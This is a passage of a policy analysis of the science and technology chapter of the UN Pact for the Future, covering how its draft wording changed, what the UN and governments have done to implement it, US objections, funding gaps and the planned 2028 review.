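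In the same item states "call on the private sector to respect human rights and uphold ethical principles" when it develops and uses these technologies. The call was also new in Rev.2. Companies develop most of the leading AI systems, so leaving them out would have been a serious gap. But the call creates no duty for companies, and states keep their promise just by making it. It also adds little, because the UN's principles on business and human rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, already hold companies responsible for respecting rights. The EU had gone further in December 2023, asking for safeguards and for due diligence, which would have required a company to look for the harm its system might do and act on what it found.

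The other two decisions concern people whom technology often leaves out. States will ensure that people in vulnerable situations benefit from new technology and help develop it. They will also use technology to advance equity for people with disabilities, partly by making assistive technologies available. AI already helps with this, for instance in software that describes images aloud to blind people.

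In the Rev.2 version of this action, states recognised that technology brings opportunities and risks for all human rights, "including the right to development", but that phrase was gone by Rev.4. The General Assembly proclaimed this right in 1986, with the United States voting against, and developing countries have long used it to argue that richer states owe them cooperation. The text still refers to "all human rights", so governments that recognise the right to development can still say that it is included, but developing countries lost an explicit link between that right and access to technology.

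### Action 31: women and girls

States are more direct about harm in Action 31 than anywhere else in the chapter. They are "gravely concerned" about the digital gap between men and women and the serious risks that rapid technological change can pose to women and girls. They decide to address violence (including sexual and gender-based violence), trafficking, harassment, bias and discrimination that "occur through or are amplified by the use of technology".

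The list in Rev.1 covered violence, harassment, bias and discrimination. Rev.2 added trafficking, and by Rev.4 the co-facilitators had also added sexual violence and a reference to women migrant workers. AI can contribute to these harms. People use image generators to make fake sexual pictures of real women, and a recruitment system trained on past hiring decisions can learn to prefer men.

"Address" is still a weak verb for harms this serious. A government could address fake sexual images by making them a crime, requiring websites to remove them or running an awareness campaign, and any of these would satisfy the text. The other decision in Action 31 is to use education, jobs and research opportunities to address the barriers that keep women and girls from using technology and from working and leading in science. This also leaves governments to choose the measures, though it at least specifies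 the areas in which to act.

### Action 32: Indigenous, traditional and local knowledge

In the title of Action 32, states promise to "protect, build on and complement" Indigenous, traditional and local knowledge. The only decision under it is to "foster synergies" between that knowledge and science, which has little to do with protection. Rev.1 would also have committed states to identifying and reducing the risks of combining the two, but the co-facilitators removed this in Rev.2.

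Protection comes instead from the introductory paragraph, where states say that technology should suit the needs of Indigenous Peoples and other communities "in line with the principle of free, prior and informed consent, as appropriate". Under this principle, a community can accept or refuse a project before it begins, without pressure and properly informed about what it involves. Rev.2 did not mention consent, but it had been added by Rev.4, along with the words "as appropriate". The text does not specify who judges when consent is appropriate. In practice that will usually be the government, which may be backing the project.

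An AI developer might want to train a translation system on recordings of an Indigenous language, or a drug-discovery system on a community's knowledge of medicinal plants. The community could cite Action 32 to argue that the developer should ask permission first. The developer could answer that the recordings were already online, and Action 32 would not settle the dispute.

### Action 33: the UN's own role

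A request to the Secretary-General has more practical force than the other items because he works for the member states and his staff have to respond. In Action 33, states ask him to strengthen the UN's ability to use science and technology in its own work, including through foresight, the systematic study of possible futures. They also ask him to "monitor and measure" global progress in closing the technology gap between and within developed and developing countries. This is the closest the chapter comes to an indicator, but states let the UN decide what to measure and did not ask for a report by any date.

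The UN later assigned the work to its trade and development body (UNCTAD), UN DESA and the International Labour Organization. It also added dated milestones, listed in *Action 33(a)*, including an UNCTAD report on technology, the tenth meeting of an existing forum and a labour report on AI. The UN can use these milestones to record that a publication came out or a meeting took place, but they don't measure whether the gap has narrowed.

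The second request is to help governments use science and technology for development, including by "exploring ways to strengthen" UN country teams, the staff of UN agencies working in a country. In the Rev.2 draft the Secretary-General was to strengthen the teams, but by Rev.4 he only had to explore how. A country team with technical expertise could help a government with few AI specialists, because it would be nearby and have nothing to sell. But the four milestones in the UN's *Action 33(b)* are a conference, training, a series of events and some policy briefs, and none is specifically about the country teams.

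States also changed the wording on the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. The zero draft and Rev.1 "welcomed" its establishment, but from Rev.2 onward states only "take note" of it. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001) defines such wording as expressing "neither approval nor disapproval". The Board did not depend on the Pact for its existence, since the Secretary-General had set it up before states adopted the Pact, but the change means that it cannot claim the member states' endorsement.

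States also did not create their own body in this chapter to assess emerging technologies. The closest provision in the Pact's main text is in Action 27, which asks the Secretary-General to keep reporting on scientific developments that affect international security. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes from the Global Digital Compact. According to IISD, Guterres has listed the panel's launch as progress under the Pact. States asked for no equivalent panel on biotechnology or quantum computing.

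## What has been done under the chapter since its adoption

The UN and its member states have done a fair amount on science and technology since October 2024, but they would have done most of it without the chapter. They held yearly meetings and published regular reports, and the General Assembly renewed resolutions it had last passed in 2023. The UN has counted some of this as progress under Action 33. The steps clearly taken because of the Pact concern the Pact as a whole rather than this chapter in particular.

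| Step | Date | Link to the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| UN tracking system and public dashboard | By July 2025 | Exist because of the Pact as a whole |
| UNCTAD technology report and tenth science and technology forum | April and May 2025 | Would have happened anyway, but the UN lists them under Action 33 |
| Resolution 79/334 on rapid technological change | 5 September 2025 | Mentions the Pact, but continues a 2023 resolution |
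| Resolution 80/147 on science, technology and innovation | 15 December 2025 | Continues a 2023 resolution |
| 2026 science and technology forum | First half of 2026 | Would have happened anyway |
| Stocktaking meeting of the General Assembly | 14 July 2026 | Happened because of the Pact as a whole |

### Measuring the technology gap

In the General Assembly's debate of 7 October 2024, Cuba's delegate listed five things he wanted done immediately, according to the Assembly's record. One, which covered both requests in Action 33, was for the Secretary-General to propose ways to strengthen the UN's capacity to measure progress on the digital divide and to help governments use science and technology. He warned that this should not become "an excuse to expand the bureaucratic apparatus".

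In March 2025 Guterres said in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Informal Interactive Dialogue* that he had set up a steering committee that he chairs, six working groups and an internal tracking system to carry out the Pact. One group covers digital technologies, but none covers science and technology more widely. In the technology part of the speech, he discussed only the Compact and AI.

By July 2025 the UN had also put a public dashboard online at member states' request. The United Nations' *Overview of the UN's progress* (2025) counts 363 commitments in the Pact and its annexes, and the dashboard tracks the UN's progress on its own share of them. It covers the work of UN officials and cannot show whether laboratories in poor countries are catching up.

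By December 2025, the UN had marked as complete three of its four milestones for the request to measure the technology gap. At least two of these had little to do with the Pact. One was the tenth forum in its series, and UNCTAD's milestone included the 28th session of a UN commission on science and technology. The fourth milestone, a report by a group of ten high-level representatives, was still in progress. The group was to assess how science and technology are changing, point out gaps and recommend ways to strengthen the UN's capacity. The report comes closest to what Cuba asked for, but like the other milestones, it is not a new way to measure the gap.

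In UN resolution 79/334, states cite 2.6 billion people without internet access and note that women make up only 12 per cent of AI researchers. But figures like these do not show whether poorer countries are catching up in research or can get the technology they ask for.

Another request in the Pact about measurement got much further. States had called for an expert group to develop measures of progress that go beyond gross domestic product (GDP). According to IISD, Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed reported at the July 2026 stocktake that the group had delivered its proposal within a year and that governments had begun to negotiate over it. The most likely explanation is that the GDP request came with an expert group to do the work and a process among governments to receive it, while Action 33 came with neither.

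### Country teams and the UN's own work

The UN has reported less progress on the second request, which was to help governments use science and technology and explore ways to strengthen country teams. In February 2026 it still listed all four milestones as in progress, although an open science conference in Tokyo had been due by 18 October 2025 and the other three milestones by the end of that year. The listing may have been out of date.

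Mohammed was more positive at the July 2026 stocktake. According to the UN transcript, she said country teams were using the Pact as a "practical framework" for their work with governments. In several countries, she said, the agreements that set out the UN's work now reflect the Pact's commitments on financing, social protection, digital transformation and institutional reform. She did not include science in this list. She said country teams were also helping governments with foresight, which is also in Action 33, but she presented this as work for future generations.

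She also promised that country teams would be able to draw on more expertise from across the UN, which would answer the request fairly well if it happens. But this change is part of the UN80 Initiative, which Guterres launched in March 2025 to restructure the organisation while funding was shrinking. He would have needed such a programme even without Action 33.

States had also asked the UN to make better use of technology in its own work. Guterres reported in March 2025 that UN bodies had reviewed how they use data, innovation and foresight. He credited the review with faster disaster assessments in Asia and the Pacific and stronger social security programmes in Malawi. He presented these improvements both as something the Pact called for and as part of UN 2.0, a separate modernisation programme, so the chapter accounts for at most part of the gains.

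States addressed neither of their two requests to the Scientific Advisory Board, which predates the Pact.

### What governments have done

According to a UN summary, Guy Ryder told delegates in July 2025 that member states are responsible for about 80 per cent of the Pact's actions. Their share is higher in the technology chapter, at 17 of the 19 items, so the dashboard leaves out most of the chapter's commitments.

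The main evidence of what governments have done comes from voluntary national reviews, in which countries report their own progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals. At the stocktake, Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, said most of the reviews tracked so far align with the Pact's priorities. This is weak evidence that the Pact has changed anything, because many of its priorities repeat the Goals, so a review could align with the Pact without being influenced by it.

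At the stocktake, Germany's representative said that renewables had supplied 55 per cent of the country's electricity consumption in 2025, up from 10 per cent twenty years earlier. This is an achievement in environmentally sound technology, but most of it came before the Pact, and the chapter's sentence on technology transfer is about developing countries.

Delegations also discussed AI. Some described national strategies for digital technology, and others wanted binding safeguards for AI, which the chapter does not provide. Mohammed cited the UN's first global dialogue on AI as an example of progress, but that dialogue comes from the Compact.

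### Two resolutions on technology

The UN General Assembly's *Impact of rapid technological change* (2025), which Mexico tabled and which became resolution 79/334, welcomes the summit at which leaders adopted the Pact. It refers several times to the Compact and repeats the Compact's language in one paragraph, on digital technology and the environment. It also resolves to close the AI divide between countries through training and cooperation, and encourages the use of open AI models. States would have returned to this topic without the Pact, because they had adopted a resolution on it in July 2023 and decided then to keep discussing it.

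On technology transfer, states reaffirmed that innovation and know-how, "including the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms", drive growth and sustainable development. They took this wording almost word for word from the Addis Ababa Action Agenda, their 2015 agreement on financing development, rather than from the Pact. Unlike the Pact's sentence, it doesn't mention favourable, concessional or preferential terms, but it covers all technology, including AI, rather than only environmentally sound technologies. It also doesn't include the word "voluntary" or mention intellectual property.

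Delegations argued over how to word technology transfer in the 2023 decision on the summit's scope and again in the 2024 drafts of the Pact, probably because UN texts tend to reuse earlier wording. At least in this case, though, their colleagues chose a different old phrase a year later for the next text on technology, rather than starting from the Pact's wording.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 157 votes to 2, with 1 abstention, according to the UN General Assembly voting summary. The United States very probably cast one of the two votes against. The other probably came from Israel or Argentina, since both joined the United States in opposing similar texts that year.

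Resolution 80/147 is also part of a series. Guterres submitted his 2025 report, *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development*, because the previous resolution, from December 2023, called for it. The report deals largely with the work of UNCTAD and the UN's commission on science and technology, both much older than the Pact.

The Assembly adopted resolution 80/147 on 15 December 2025. It put all 41 of the Second Committee's resolutions to a recorded vote that day, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. A related resolution on information and communications technologies passed by 181 votes to 2, with Argentina and the United States voting against it and Israel abstaining.

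An American delegate explained that day why his government opposed another committee's resolutions on social questions and human rights. He said it negotiated only where it saw a chance to advance American priorities, and he called many of the texts "a globalist wish list". He was not talking about technology, but the same policy probably explains the American votes on the economic resolutions.

### The change in the American position

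In October 2024 the United States had many reservations about the Pact, including that it understood technology transfer to be voluntary, but its delegate said it was "proud to support the Pact" and looked forward to being fully engaged in carrying it out. The Trump administration, which took office three months later, reversed this position.

In mid-2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in Central Asia. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolutions on UN Cooperation with Parliaments* records that the American delegate told the same meeting his government would stop routinely endorsing the 2030 Agenda. He called the resolution's reaffirmation of the Agenda incompatible with US sovereignty and dissociated his country from that paragraph. The United States also opposed the plan for an AI centre in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, saying it would duplicate other work, and declined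 to support the costs. Argentina welcomed the resolution but again dissociated itself from the Pact.

That autumn the United States dissociated itself from text in 16 draft resolutions on disarmament and security. Its *Explanation of vote* objected to "unacceptable and unnecessary text" on the Sustainable Development Goals, gender or the Pact, and added that the country rejects all references to the Goals. In 2024 the United States had accepted the Pact while trying to narrow its meaning, but a year later it treated a mention of the Pact as grounds for objection. It cannot formally leave the Pact, because the Assembly has no procedure for withdrawing from a resolution, so it dissociates itself from references to the Pact in individual resolutions.

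The objection to the 2030 Agenda matters as much for the chapter as the objection to the Pact, because the chapter's sentence on technology transfer comes from the Agenda. A government that no longer accepts the Agenda has little reason to argue about what "as mutually agreed" means in that sentence.

The American refusal also helps the G77, at least on paper, because other countries have less reason to weaken a text for the United States if it will vote no regardless. But the G77 would still have to reckon with the EU, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. All of them voted for the resolution on information technology in committee, but abstained on the G77's own resolution on trade, which passed by 124 to 2 with 47 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). They might well abstain on stronger language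 on technology transfer too, and the countries that abstained hold much of the technology.

### Money

The South Centre's researchers criticised the chapter for having no programme to carry out its promises. The UN's Technology Facilitation Mechanism could have served as one. States set it up in 2015 to help developing countries find and use technology for the Goals, and it consists of a yearly forum, a task team drawn from UN agencies and an online platform called 2030 Connect. But it has never had much money, and the South Centre cites a 2022 UN note that called it almost entirely unfunded.

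The mechanism's forum met in person in New York in 2026, with a ministerial session and three thematic ones (United Nations, 2026). IISD reported that speakers at the 2025 forum stressed that science and technology were critical to carrying out the Pact. But the forum would have met without the Pact, because its main purpose is to prepare for the UN's yearly review of the Goals. The mechanism's platform, 2030 Connect, is less advanced. In resolution 79/334, ten years after creating the mechanism, states were still "looking forward to the expanded operationalization" of the platform.

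In that resolution, states also recognised the "important role" of the Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries in narrowing the digital gap. Türkiye had wanted such praise in the Pact. The recognition brought no funding. The Bank relies on voluntary contributions, so cuts to donors' aid budgets threaten it more directly than cuts to the UN's regular budget, and both were under way. Guterres said in March 2025 that resources were "shrinking across the board", and by December a UN committee was describing a liquidity crisis, a shortage of cash to pay for the year's work.

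The Technology Facilitation Mechanism is vulnerable in another way, because its task team relies on staff paid by other UN agencies and loses capacity when those agencies shrink. A forum can survive that, since a few days of meetings take little staff time. Advising individual governments takes much more, as in the pilot programme that helps them write national plans for science and technology.

In July 2026, Mohammed reported that multilateral development banks had found at least 700 billion dollars in additional lending capacity. Some of that could pay for laboratories or computing centres, and because Action 29 refers to financing "from all sources", states could count it towards their promise on research. But the total covers lending for every purpose, including roads and hospitals, and borrowers will have to repay the loans.

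### The review in 2028

In paragraph 17 of the Pact, states call for a review of its implementation by 2028. Baerbock told the stocktake that heads of state and government would conduct the review at the start of the Assembly's 83rd session, which opens in September 2028. Governments want to link the review to a summit on the Sustainable Development Goals in 2027 and to the separate review of the Compact.

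At a meeting in July 2025, delegations suggested dividing the review of the Pact into a technical part based on data and a political part for leaders. Some asked for the review to be based on a report by the Secretary-General. Philemon Yang, then president of the General Assembly, said the review should not be merely procedural. Civil society groups have started to keep their own record. According to IISD, the Summit of the Future Information Clearinghouse published a report on the first year that covers all five chapters.

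States have still not set indicators for the technology chapter. Ryder suggested using progress on the Sustainable Development Goals instead, since the Pact is supposed to speed up that progress. The Goals have indicators for research spending as a share of GDP and for researchers per million people, which would fit parts of Action 29. Neither measures who has access to AI, and a rise in either would not show that the Pact had caused it.

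Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to write any report that the leaders read in 2028.
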